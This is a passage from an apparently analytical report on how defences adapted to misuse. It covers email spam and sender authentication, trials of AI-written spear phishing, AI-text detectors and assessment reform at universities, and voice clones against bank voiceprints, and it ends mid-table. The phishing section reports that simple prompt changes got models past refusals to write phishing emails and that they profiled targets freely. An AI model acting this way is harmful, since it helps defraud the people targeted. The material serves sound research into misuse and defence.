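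Many domain owners have also complied in a way that gives little protection, because Google and Microsoft both accept a DMARC policy that requests no action against mail that fails the check. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, analysed the public mail records of the million most popular domains in July 2026. About 458,000 of them had a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of those had a policy requesting that receiving services quarantine or reject all failing mail, down 0.44 percentage points in a month. More than 58,000 domains had published the same minimal record, which Berezin takes to be starter text that people copied and never revisited. The number of domains with any record is still growing, with EasyDMARC (2026), another vendor, finding one on 52.1% of the top 1.8 million domains, up from 47.7% a year earlier.

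*Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) gives a figure closer to actual harm. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year before. Google credited the security features it had added over the year, including a language model trained on spam and phishing that blocked 20% more spam than before. Google did not separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the sender rules, and users may have reported a smaller share of the scams they received.

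### How much malicious mail AI writes

Barracuda, an email security company, worked with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago to estimate how much malicious mail comes from language models. They analysed hundreds of thousands of messages that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

Nobody can tell for certain from a single email whether a person or an AI wrote it. The researchers therefore tested their detectors on emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, assuming that people had written practically all of them. When a detector flagged one of these emails as AI-written, it was almost certainly wrong. These errors gave the researchers each detector's *false positive rate*, the share of human-written emails it wrongly flags. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated themselves. All three detection methods showed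 AI use rising steadily after ChatGPT's release.

Using the most precise of the three, they estimated that language models had written at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (BEC) messages by April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the AI-written messages as more formal and polished than human-written ones, with fewer grammatical mistakes, but no more urgent. Some were reworded copies of one another, which suggests that attackers were testing which version got past filters or drew more clicks. Graham had predicted in 2002 that spammers would vary their text automatically if services began to block exact copies.

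The sample contains only messages that Barracuda caught, so if AI-written phishing evades detection better than other phishing, the true share is higher. The method also assumes that people's own writing did not become more like that of chatbots after 2022.

*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, was not worried by AI's share of bulk spam as long as the spam remained text. AI had mostly improved the attackers' English. They still had to send the messages from somewhere, and a mail service can judge a server's record however well the messages are written.

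### Trials of AI-written phishing

Fred Heiding and colleagues ran an early test of AI-written phishing on 112 volunteers in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). Between 30% and 44% clicked the link in emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of psychological techniques. In the control group, which received generic phishing emails, 19% to 28% clicked.

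The gap had closed by the group's next trial, first published later in 2024. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities for what was described to them as a study of targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for each person, typically read two to five sources, compiled a profile and wrote an email to match. The profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. The models' safeguards did little to stop this. Simple prompt changes got round refusals to write the emails, and the models never refused to research a target.

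| Type of email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54% figures is roughly 20 percentage points. The trial shows that the AI emails worked far better than generic ones, but it was too small to establish that they worked as well as the experts'.

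Later studies were much larger. A 2025 study by Weinz and colleagues covered more than 36,000 recipients in three organisations. AI-written emails without personal details drew click rates above 30% in some cases, mainly at smaller companies. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested automated personalisation on about 7,700 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. Open-weight models running on the team's own hardware compiled the employees' profiles and wrote the personalised emails, so no provider could have noticed or refused those requests. The team did use a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write the generic AI email and to generate training examples for the local model that wrote the personalised emails.

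About 10% of people who received an AI-personalised email clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one. Emails personalised by a researcher did best, at 24.2%, though only 99 people received one. Among people sent AI-personalised emails, those with the longest profiles clicked least, perhaps because the model paraphrased long profiles vaguely but repeated the few facts in short ones.

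The threefold advantage of personalised emails over generic ones is probably overstated, because personalised emails went only to employees with some public information online, while most generic emails went to employees with none. Among smaller groups with public information, the rates for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%. The university had also warned everybody that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates.

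The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The researcher needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails by hand, or about half an hour per click. Criminals don't seem to have made full use of this yet. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI emails based on people's social media posts with real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Language models acting as judges scored the AI emails between 75% and 92% for personalisation, depending on which model wrote them, and the real ones 8.6%.

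### Why bulk spam is easier to contain

Spammers depend on sending messages in bulk, which makes their campaigns easier to detect. A campaign of a million messages soon reaches people who press the "report spam" button, and the service can then block the rest. Google says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures are right, up to 15 million a day still get through.

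The economics also favour the defender against bulk spam. Graham estimated that spam gets at most 15 responses per million messages. A filter that lets through one message in a thousand cuts that to 15 per billion, which makes many campaigns not worth running. But an attacker attempting business email compromise may need only one finance director to approve one transfer. Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches.

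That rarity makes targeted phishing hard to filter too. Suppose a company receives a million messages, of which 100 are spear phishing, and its detector catches 97% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages. It will flag 97 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate messages, so only about one flagged message in a hundred will be an attack. Staff who have to check them all may well stop looking carefully.

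Better detectors would help, and language models may provide them. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing in a set of 381 emails, with no false positives. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate. A detector that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would have a 15% chance of getting all 18 right, so the test is weak evidence of how such a model would perform in an ordinary inbox.

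Commercial filters have performed poorly in the few published tests. In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Opara and colleagues tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o against Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Heiding and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such emails can evade the filters of major email services. At the German university, the spam filter flagged just 1 of 3,949 messages, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the university had put the sending server on a list of approved senders so that the exercise could go ahead.

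Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to rely on link scanners and lists of blocked web addresses works only if the message contains a link, and many now do not. Conversational messages, which ask the recipient to reply or carry out a routine task, made up 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026). An attacker can exchange a few pleasantries with an accounts clerk before mentioning new bank details.

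An attacker who automates spear phishing and sends thousands of personalised emails will probably reuse the same domains and sender names, which can help filters detect the emails as they would bulk mail. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught their own campaign by its sender names once someone had spotted the pattern. An email service has to receive enough of the emails for the pattern to show, so this doesn't help against a criminal who writes to only five people.

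Some phishing will always reach the reader, and some readers will click. The evidence that training prevents clicking is mixed. Czybik and colleagues have more confidence in limiting the damage, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough, and by giving each account access only to what its owner needs. If the attacker wants a payment, the company can confirm the request by phoning a number it already has, and the bank may still stop the transfer.

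### The four dates for email

| Date | Original spam | AI-written mail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability publicly available | Mid-1990s | November 2022 |
| Misuse documented at scale | 1997, with Rand and Vixie's list | June 2025, with Barracuda's results |
| Defence in force | October 1997, on networks that used the list | Before the capability, for bulk mail |
| Fall in harm measured | No clear date | December 2024, if user reports count |

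The first blocklist came about three years after the green card advertisements, though it protected only the customers of networks that chose to use it. For AI-written bulk mail, the adaptation lag is negative, because blocklists, filters and authentication were working before ChatGPT existed. The lag would be about 15 months if measured to the first new rule, in February 2024, but Google presented that rule as a remedy for badly configured senders and would have had reason to introduce it even if chatbots didn't exist.

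The third row has no equivalent entry for targeted phishing. An attacker who writes to a few dozen people never reaches the threshold of 5,000 messages a day. Google also doesn't apply its sender rules to mail sent to Workspace accounts, the paid service many companies use, and BEC attackers try to steal money from companies.

### Lost mail and dependence on two companies

Filters also mark some legitimate messages as spam. Graham thought that for most users, missing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving spam, and that these errors became more dangerous as filters improved, because people stop checking a junk folder that is nearly always right. Google's announcements give the share of spam that Gmail blocks, but not the share of legitimate mail it blocks. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would misclassify about 18 emails a year for someone who receives 50 legitimate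 ones a day.

This problem is worse for people who run their own mail servers. One reader of Berezin's article, who runs a pair of servers for family members, said that Gmail usually marks their messages as spam and that Hotmail claims the server is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that Microsoft has a form for getting off its internal list, but senders sometimes get no answer or only a stock reply.

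Many organisations have stopped running their own mail servers. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that receive email used their own server, and by July 2026 22.4% did. Google now receives the mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next largest provider that Berezin could identify has 1.9%. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) found earlier that about 24% of popular domains used one of the two companies, on a slightly broader definition.

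This concentration is part of why the defences work. A service with billions of mailboxes detects a new campaign quickly, and few businesses can ignore a rule that Gmail enforces. The 2024 requirements applied to senders in every country at once and needed no legislation, but this also meant that no legislature reviewed them. An outage or a badly judged filter change at either company would now affect more than a third of popular domains.

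Attackers also benefit from the concentration. Graham argued in 2002 that people should use many different filters, because a spammer would then struggle to write a message that got past all of them. Today a spammer can use a chatbot to produce fifty versions of an email, test them on a Gmail account and an Outlook account, and learn a good deal about which versions will reach other users of those services.

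## Cheating in schools and universities: detecting AI text or changing the assessment

Provider safeguards barely apply to cheating on essays, because providers have no reason to make their chatbots refuse to write essays. A provider could hide a statistical mark in its chatbot's text, but a student could remove it by rewording the essay. Schools and universities therefore have to deal with this misuse almost entirely on their own.

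When a student hands in an essay written by a chatbot, teachers and employers can no longer use the mark to judge what the student can do. The student has also skipped work that was meant to teach them something. Institutions can respond by checking finished work for AI-written text, or by changing the assessment so that a chatbot can't complete it for the student.

### How students use AI

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, carried out in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. In the poll, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. Most of this use was not cheating in the ordinary sense.

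| Use in preparing assessed work | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% |
| Summarising an article | 49% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% |

Students could choose several answers, so the groups overlap. The share who said they had included AI text directly rose from 3% in the 2024 survey to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Some of these students may have had permission, and other students may have done it without admitting it. The question asked what students had ever done, so the answers don't show what share of essays a chatbot wrote.

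A large study in *Science* put the rate of AI cheating at 9% (cited in Kumar, 2026, *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*). Kumar, who teaches at a university, points out that the data come from spring 2024, when AI essays were often shallow and full of errors. The current rate is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

### From school bans to supervised exams

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By early January 2023, New York City's public schools, the largest school district in the US, had restricted it on their networks and devices. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT banned in New York schools* (2023) quoted the education department's worries about learning, safety and accuracy. Other large districts, including Los Angeles, blocked the site, according to Education Week (2023).

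The block did not cover pupils' own phones or their computers at home, where they do their homework. David Banks, the city's schools chancellor, wrote in Chalkbeat that schools could also ask for access. He blamed the restriction on "knee-jerk fear" and promised to help teachers and pupils explore the technology. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban* (2023) reported the end of the ban on 18 May, about four months after it began.

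Detectors arrived at about the same time. OpenAI published one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough. In April 2023 Turnitin added an AI detector to its plagiarism checker, which many universities already used, so their teachers could get an AI score without buying or learning a new product.

Supervised exams returned more slowly. Stephenson and Armstrong note that many universities replaced exam halls with 24-hour take-home papers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that some kept them afterwards. Those universities had given up supervised exams, their best defence against chatbots, shortly before chatbots became widely available. By December 2025, 65% of students said their assessment had changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier.

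Professional bodies had moved exams online too. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has almost 260,000 members, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. ACCA used to let candidates sit exams at home while an invigilator watched remotely. By early November 2025, it had told students that this would largely end in March 2026, according to PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025). Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating methods were outpacing the safeguards, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

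Regulators have gradually given up on detection. Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA) published principles for reforming assessment in November 2023. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), a guide that TEQSA commissioned, called detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible".

England's university regulator reached a similar view after research with more than 300 students and staff. The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the knowledge those assessments are meant to test. It concluded that secure assessment would often be the most effective response. Universities that fall short of the regulator's requirements could face sanctions, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator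 Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026).

A week later England's exams regulator, Ofqual, wrote to the exam boards. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) promised proposals for changing the coursework in A-level history and the three English A levels, which pupils usually take at 18. Ofqual identified unsupervised extended writing as a particular risk.

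### How AI-text detectors work

Many early detectors relied on *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The detector goes through the text and records the probability that a model gave to each word before seeing it. For a text of *n* words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).**

Some detectors measure a text's perplexity, which is higher when its words are less predictable. If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, for example, the perplexity would be 10. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity, and these detectors flag any text below some threshold. Other detectors are classifiers, which developers train on many human and AI texts until the software can tell most of them apart.

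Some people also write predictably, especially in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set had 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum. The other had 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14.

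The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays. On the TOEFL essays, their average false positive rate was 61.22% (Liang 2025, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*). All seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

The two groups differed in age and task as well as first language, so the comparison alone can't show that limited vocabulary caused the errors. A second experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. A non-native student could therefore reduce the risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT, even though the detectors are meant to catch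 its use.

Cheats could easily avoid detection. In one test, the best of seven detectors caught every college admission essay that ChatGPT wrote. After ChatGPT was given one more instruction, to use literary language, no detector caught more than 13% of the essays.

These results describe software from early 2023. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 guide for educators, considers detectors quite effective on text copied straight from a chatbot. In 2026, the Office for Students still judged that detectors do not identify AI use consistently and reliably. Both judgments can be true because students often edit what they copy, and a detector that works only on unedited text will mostly catch the least careful cheats. In the HEPI survey, twice as many students had edited AI text before including it as had included it directly.

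### What markers notice

Human markers may do worse than software. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe et al., 2024) describes an experiment at the University of Reading in which researchers submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to exams in five psychology modules, covering every year of the degree. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, missed 94% of the AI submissions, even though the researchers had used AI in the most detectable way they could.

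The AI answers also scored about half a classification boundary higher than the students' answers on average. British universities usually set these boundaries ten marks apart, so the advantage was around five marks. The AI submissions did better than random groups of the same number of student submissions 83.4% of the time.

The experiment covered one department and an older model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Its design does reproduce ordinary marking well, because the markers did not know that some scripts were fake and so had no special reason to look for them. The 2025 guide for educators suggests that academics may hesitate to report a suspicious script because they cannot independently check it.

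Training markers to look harder for AI text can lead to false accusations. In a study reported by FE Week, in which markers looked for AI-generated scripts, superficial answers and answers that strayed from the question were typical of AI, but also of weaker students. A marker who relies on these signs will wrongly accuse weaker students most often. As chatbots improve, fewer of the scripts with these faults will be AI-written.

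### How many accused students are innocent

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector, and a chatbot wrote 100 of them. If the detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it flags 80 AI-written essays and 18 human-written ones, so almost one accusation in five is false. If it wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it flags 90 human-written essays, and more than half of the accused students are innocent.

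| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False positive rate | Guilty students accused | Innocent students accused | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 24 | 19 | 45% |
| 100 | 2% | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 500 | 2% | 400 | 10 | 2% |
| 500 | 10% | 400 | 50 | 11% |

The same detector can be fairly trustworthy in one class and nearly useless in another, depending on the share of students who cheat. A university that doesn't know that share can't tell which row applies to it.

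The overall false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of students. Suppose non-native speakers wrote 90 of the 900 honest essays in the first example. If the detector wrongly flagged 14 of those and 4 of the other 810, its overall false positive rate would still be 2%.

Students hand in many pieces of work, which raises the risk further. If each honest essay has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, a student who writes 40 has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. This assumes the errors are independent, but they probably concentrate on students whose style resembles a chatbot's, and those students may be accused repeatedly.

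A teacher judging whether a pupil used AI may have little evidence besides the text, whereas a mail service can also consider the sender's history. Mistakes are also more serious in schools. A wrongly flagged email goes to a junk folder, but pupils in England who use AI in coursework without disclosing it can lose an entire GCSE or A level, as Tes' *Ofqual: Using AI for coursework risks 'life-altering' penalties* (2026) reported. The student complaints body OIA stresses that universities must investigate fairly, and says its complaints data cannot show how much AI use goes undetected.

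Detection can affect even students who are never accused. In the HEPI survey, 42% said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI for their studies, down from 53% a year earlier. One student who didn't use AI for assignments described avoiding certain words in case they set off a detector, which may have made their writing worse.

A detector score might still justify talking to the student about the essay. If the student can explain the essay's argument and sources, that is better evidence than the score. But a university that wants this evidence from every student has to change the assessment.

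### Supervised exams

An exam in a supervised room shows that a particular person could answer the questions in a limited time without outside help. Requiring handwriting without supervision doesn't show this, because a student at home can copy out a chatbot's answer. In the exam room, handwriting makes it harder to use a computer, but it puts students who can't write quickly or legibly at a disadvantage.

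Supervision also has to work. One of Kumar's students, sitting at the back of a lecture hall, saw many others consult ChatGPT on their phones during an in-class assessment. Smart glasses may be harder to spot. Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an assessment expert who thinks wearable AI has doomed exams in their present form and that banning the devices won't solve the problem. Ofqual has told exam boards to make sure by summer 2027 that invigilators know how to identify such devices.

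Exams add relatively little staff time. The figures below are for an invented course of 200 students in which marking takes 20 minutes per student, a two-hour exam needs five invigilators, and an oral exam lasts 20 minutes.

| Format | Supervising or examining | Marking | Total staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Supervised exam | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| Oral exam with two examiners | 133 | 0 | 133 |
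| Essay, then an oral exam with one examiner | 67 | 67 | 133 |

The calculation leaves out the cost of the room and of special arrangements. Disabled students may need extra time, a computer or a separate room, and each of these needs more supervision.

In-person exams place a burden on students who live far from an exam centre, and university budgets don't account for it. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students responding to ACCA's announcement said that Northern Ireland had only one centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. ACCA still allows remote exams for candidates who have medical needs or no available centre. These exceptions protect the people who would suffer most from a complete ban, but remote exams are less secure.

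The effect on learning is disputed. Lodge and colleagues warn that institutions may fall back on timed exams because these are familiar, which could worsen inequities and leave students with less varied and realistic tasks. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do, in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026). Coate considers such exams a poor test of students' skills.

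The Office for Students argues that students have less reason to learn when AI can complete their assessments. Dickinson and Marshall (2026), in *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, similarly say that students are choosing rationally in a system that has removed the incentives to learn. If they are right, a student who knows an exam is coming will use a chatbot differently during the term. This is plausible, but measuring the effect would require comparing similar courses with and without supervised exams.

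### Oral examinations and records of drafting

In an oral examination, the examiner can ask why a student chose one explanation over another and follow up on the answer. This tests whether the student understands the work, but a student who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully may still pass. Business schools have been bringing back oral defences of written work, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). Their deans hope to prevent "cognitive surrender", in which students hand their thinking over to AI.

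The main obstacle to oral exams is time, as the table shows. Examining a random tenth of students on each essay would take less time, adding about seven hours in the hypothetical course. Someone who cheated on ten essays would have a 65% chance of at least one oral exam. Spot checks deter cheating but don't verify the work of students who were not picked.

Oral exams suit some disabled students, such as those who find writing difficult, but disadvantage others, such as those with a stammer or severe anxiety. Holding them online would help students who live far away but make the exams less secure. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR*, a summary of the university's approach, lists online oral exams among the formats that AI tools put at risk. Lodge and colleagues mention deepfakes as a reason to scrutinise anything students do digitally.

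*Records of drafting* include notes, earlier versions and the editing history that a word processor saves. They can show that a text developed over several days, with false starts and corrections, but not where the words came from, because a student can type out a chatbot's essay slowly and add a few corrections.

Kumar describes one student who tried to use such a record as a defence. The student sent a link to a ChatGPT conversation that began with a supposed first draft, which closely matched the submitted essay. A detector called Pangram rated the draft as 100% AI, and according to the log, the conversation had started after Kumar confronted the student.

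Records are still useful to honest students, who otherwise have no way of answering a false accusation. Loughborough University's *What UK Universities Tell Students About Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of guidance from 50 universities, argues that students need to know what evidence to keep. Students can keep the records anywhere, and staff need to read them only in a dispute. But someone who dictates essays or drafts on paper may have an editing history that looks suspicious, so a missing or unusual record is poor evidence of guilt. Keeping drafts may also encourage students to revise, but only if teachers comment on them.

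### Sydney's secure and open assessments

Many universities have tried to permit some uses of AI and forbid others, for example by letting students ask it for ideas but not for paragraphs. These rules are *discursive*, meaning that they set out what students may do. Lodge and colleagues think such rules rarely work, because permitting any use of AI in an unsupervised task usually means permitting it to do the whole task. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, an essay in favour of Sydney's policy, argues for *structural* changes, which alter the assessment itself.

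The University of Sydney (2024) announced such a change in November 2024. From the first semester of 2025 students could use AI in assessments by default, except in exams and tests or where teaching staff decided otherwise. From the second semester the university moved to what it calls a two-lane approach:

- **Secure assessments** take place in person. They test whether students have achieved what the degree promises, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI.
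- **Open assessments** are unsupervised. They help students learn, and students may use any relevant tool, including AI.

Universitas 21 (2025), a university network, reported that the University of Sydney was reclassifying about 25,000 assessments. Students must disclose their use of AI in open assessments, but the university doesn't rely on their honesty to certify what they know. The University of Glasgow's *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* (2026) makes a similar division, with one scenario for supervised work and another for unsupervised work.

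The division between open and secure work fails if the open work counts for too much. In a hypothetical course, coursework counts for 70% of the mark, an exam counts for 30%, and the pass mark is 50%. A student who scores 70 on coursework written by a chatbot and 20 in the exam gets 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55, and passes. To prevent this, Lodge and colleagues describe making the secure task a *hurdle* that students must clear to pass the course, whatever they score elsewhere.

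Universities also have to decide how many secure tasks a degree needs. If every course has one, the university can act quickly and each teacher keeps control, but staff must schedule and supervise dozens of tasks. Lodge and colleagues see more promise in planning secure assessments across the whole degree. This requires fewer tasks and could eventually reduce the workload, although the transition is expensive and may meet resistance from teachers who want to run their own courses. Planning across the degree works better in nursing, where students take much the same courses, than in degrees where students choose freely. Universities can start with a mixture of the two approaches.

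Fewer secure tasks would mean fewer journeys for remote students and fewer special arrangements for disabled students, but each task would matter more. Fully online degrees have no obvious way to run secure tasks, and Lodge and colleagues say universities should consider these degrees carefully. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, agrees that relying on detectors will not work, but notes that most English universities are redesigning assessment with little money and no plan to follow.

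Sydney's policy is too new for there to be good evidence of its effect on learning. One risk of the open lane is that a student can let AI do all the work and discover only in the secure exam how little they have learned. Rust (2026) nevertheless argues, in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, that universities can secure assessment without scrapping coursework and returning to traditional exams. Coursework can still give students practice and feedback if its mark no longer has to prove what they have learned.

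### Whether the old assessments were any good

Some academics think AI has exposed an existing problem with assessment. Villena (2026) argues in *Verifiable judgment* that if a machine can produce so much assessed work, the assessments were probably measuring the wrong thing. Essay assignments that mainly reward a tidy summary of other people's views may have given universities little evidence of students' judgement.

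However, a task that a machine can do may still be a good test of a person. A calculator can do long division, but a teacher can still learn something from watching a child do it without one. The value of the test depends on what the person has to know to complete it unaided. Kumar writes that the best models now easily pass in advanced courses, so rejecting every task a machine can do would leave universities with very little written work to set. The take-home essay may have been a reasonable test that is no longer secure against cheating.

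Villena's view is more persuasive when applied to the 94% of students who use AI in some way. Many use it to get explanations they could once have got from a tutor. The Office for Students found that AI may particularly help students who are disabled or neurodivergent, or whose first language is not English. A blanket ban would take this help away from students who obey it, while doing little to stop other students from using AI.

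Legitimate use of AI can still harm learning. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients under four conditions: alone, with feedback from lecturers, with an AI tool, or with both the tool and feedback. Students with both did best, while those with only the AI tool did worst and were the most confident. The AI-only students had broken no rule, so detecting cheating would not have helped them.

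*Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a commentary on the English research, reports that some students felt pressed to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn, because they were short of time or saw it as the most reliable route to a good grade. A student who believes classmates are getting better marks with AI has a reason to use it too, and a secure assessment removes some of that pressure.

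### The four dates for education

ChatGPT gave the public the ability to generate text with AI in November 2022. Documentation of misuse at scale can reasonably be dated to HEPI's first survey, in 2024, although it found that only 3% of students included AI text directly in their work. The third date depends on the institution.

| Institution | Defence in force | Adaptation lag |
|---|---|---|
| New York City public schools | January 2023, lifted in May 2023 | 2 months |
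| University of Sydney | July 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| ACCA | March 2026 | 3 years 4 months |
| A-level history and English coursework in England | Proposals still to come | More than 4 years so far |

Blocking a website was the fastest response, since a school can do it in a day, but also the weakest, because the block doesn't affect homework. Sydney took twice as long to respond as the hypothetical school described earlier, which needed 16 months. Courses that had never given up supervised exams have a negative lag, meaning their defence was in place before the misuse began, as it was for email services facing bulk spam.

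Nobody has yet measured a fall in the harm from AI cheating. The share of students who include AI text directly in their work has quadrupled since 2024, but that figure will become harder to interpret as more universities permit it in open assessments. Comparing the same students' marks in secure and open assessments would be more informative. If the gap widened for students with easy access to AI, coursework marks would be overstating what they know. The University of Sydney is well placed to make this comparison because it now classifies its assessments as secure or open.

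## Voice cloning and how banks verify identity

A voice on the telephone no longer shows who is speaking, just as an unsupervised essay no longer shows who wrote it. Banks have an advantage over schools because they can ask for proof other than the voice, such as a tap in the bank's app. The kind of proof that helps depends on whom the fraudster is trying to deceive.

| Whom the clone deceives | What the fraudster does | Who orders the payment | What can stop it |
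|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's voiceprint system | Phones the bank as the customer | The fraudster | Proof of identity that a clone can't supply |
| A customer | Phones the customer as a relative, friend or official | The customer | A call to the real person, or a hold on the payment |
| An employee who can move money | Phones the employee as an executive or adviser | The employee | A call to the real person, or an independent approver |

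A cloned voice can deceive a bank's voiceprint system into accepting a fraudster as a customer. It can also deceive a customer or an employee into ordering a payment, as in the grandparent scam. The bank's identity checks can all work correctly without stopping this second kind of fraud, because the person ordering the payment is who they say they are.

### How a voiceprint check works

A *voiceprint* is a numerical summary of a person's voice that a bank stores and compares with a caller's voice. The US bank Chase began using voiceprints in 2018 for credit card customers who phoned. JPMorgan Chase's *Chase introduces Voice ID to credit card customers* (2018) presented them as a replacement for several security questions and compared them to fingerprints.

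Software turns the caller's recording into a *vector*, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a program that produces 192 numbers for each recording. A common way to compare the caller's vector **a** with the stored vector **b** is to measure how closely they point in the same direction:

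**similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths puts every score between −1 and 1.

Suppose a voiceprint had only three numbers, (3, 1, 2). A new recording of the customer gives (2, 1, 2), which scores 0.98. A stranger's recording gives (1, 3, −1), which scores 0.32. A bank that accepts scores above 0.6 would admit the customer and refuse the stranger.

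A customer's voice varies from call to call, and a cold or a bad line can lower their score. Raising the threshold therefore keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers. In the hypothetical bank below, customers score 0.70 on average (standard deviation 0.05), strangers speaking in their own voices score 0.20 (0.10), and clones of customers score 0.60 (0.08). Each group's scores follow a bell curve.

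| Threshold | Customers rejected | Strangers admitted | Clones admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 50% | Almost none | 11% |

A threshold of 0.6 would be a good setting if nobody could clone voices. It would meet the accuracy limits for biometric checks in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), allows at most one false match in 10,000 and recommends rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine users. But the false match rate covers only strangers who don't try to imitate the customer, so the hypothetical bank could meet both limits and still admit half of all clones. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would keep out most clones but also reject half of genuine customers.

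### Clones against voiceprints

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice verification model against cloned voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. The team, from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank, made the clones by training three open-source programs on 20 minutes of speech from each person. The model's threshold was set to admit 0.01% of impostors.

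| Cloning program | Average similarity to the real voice | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
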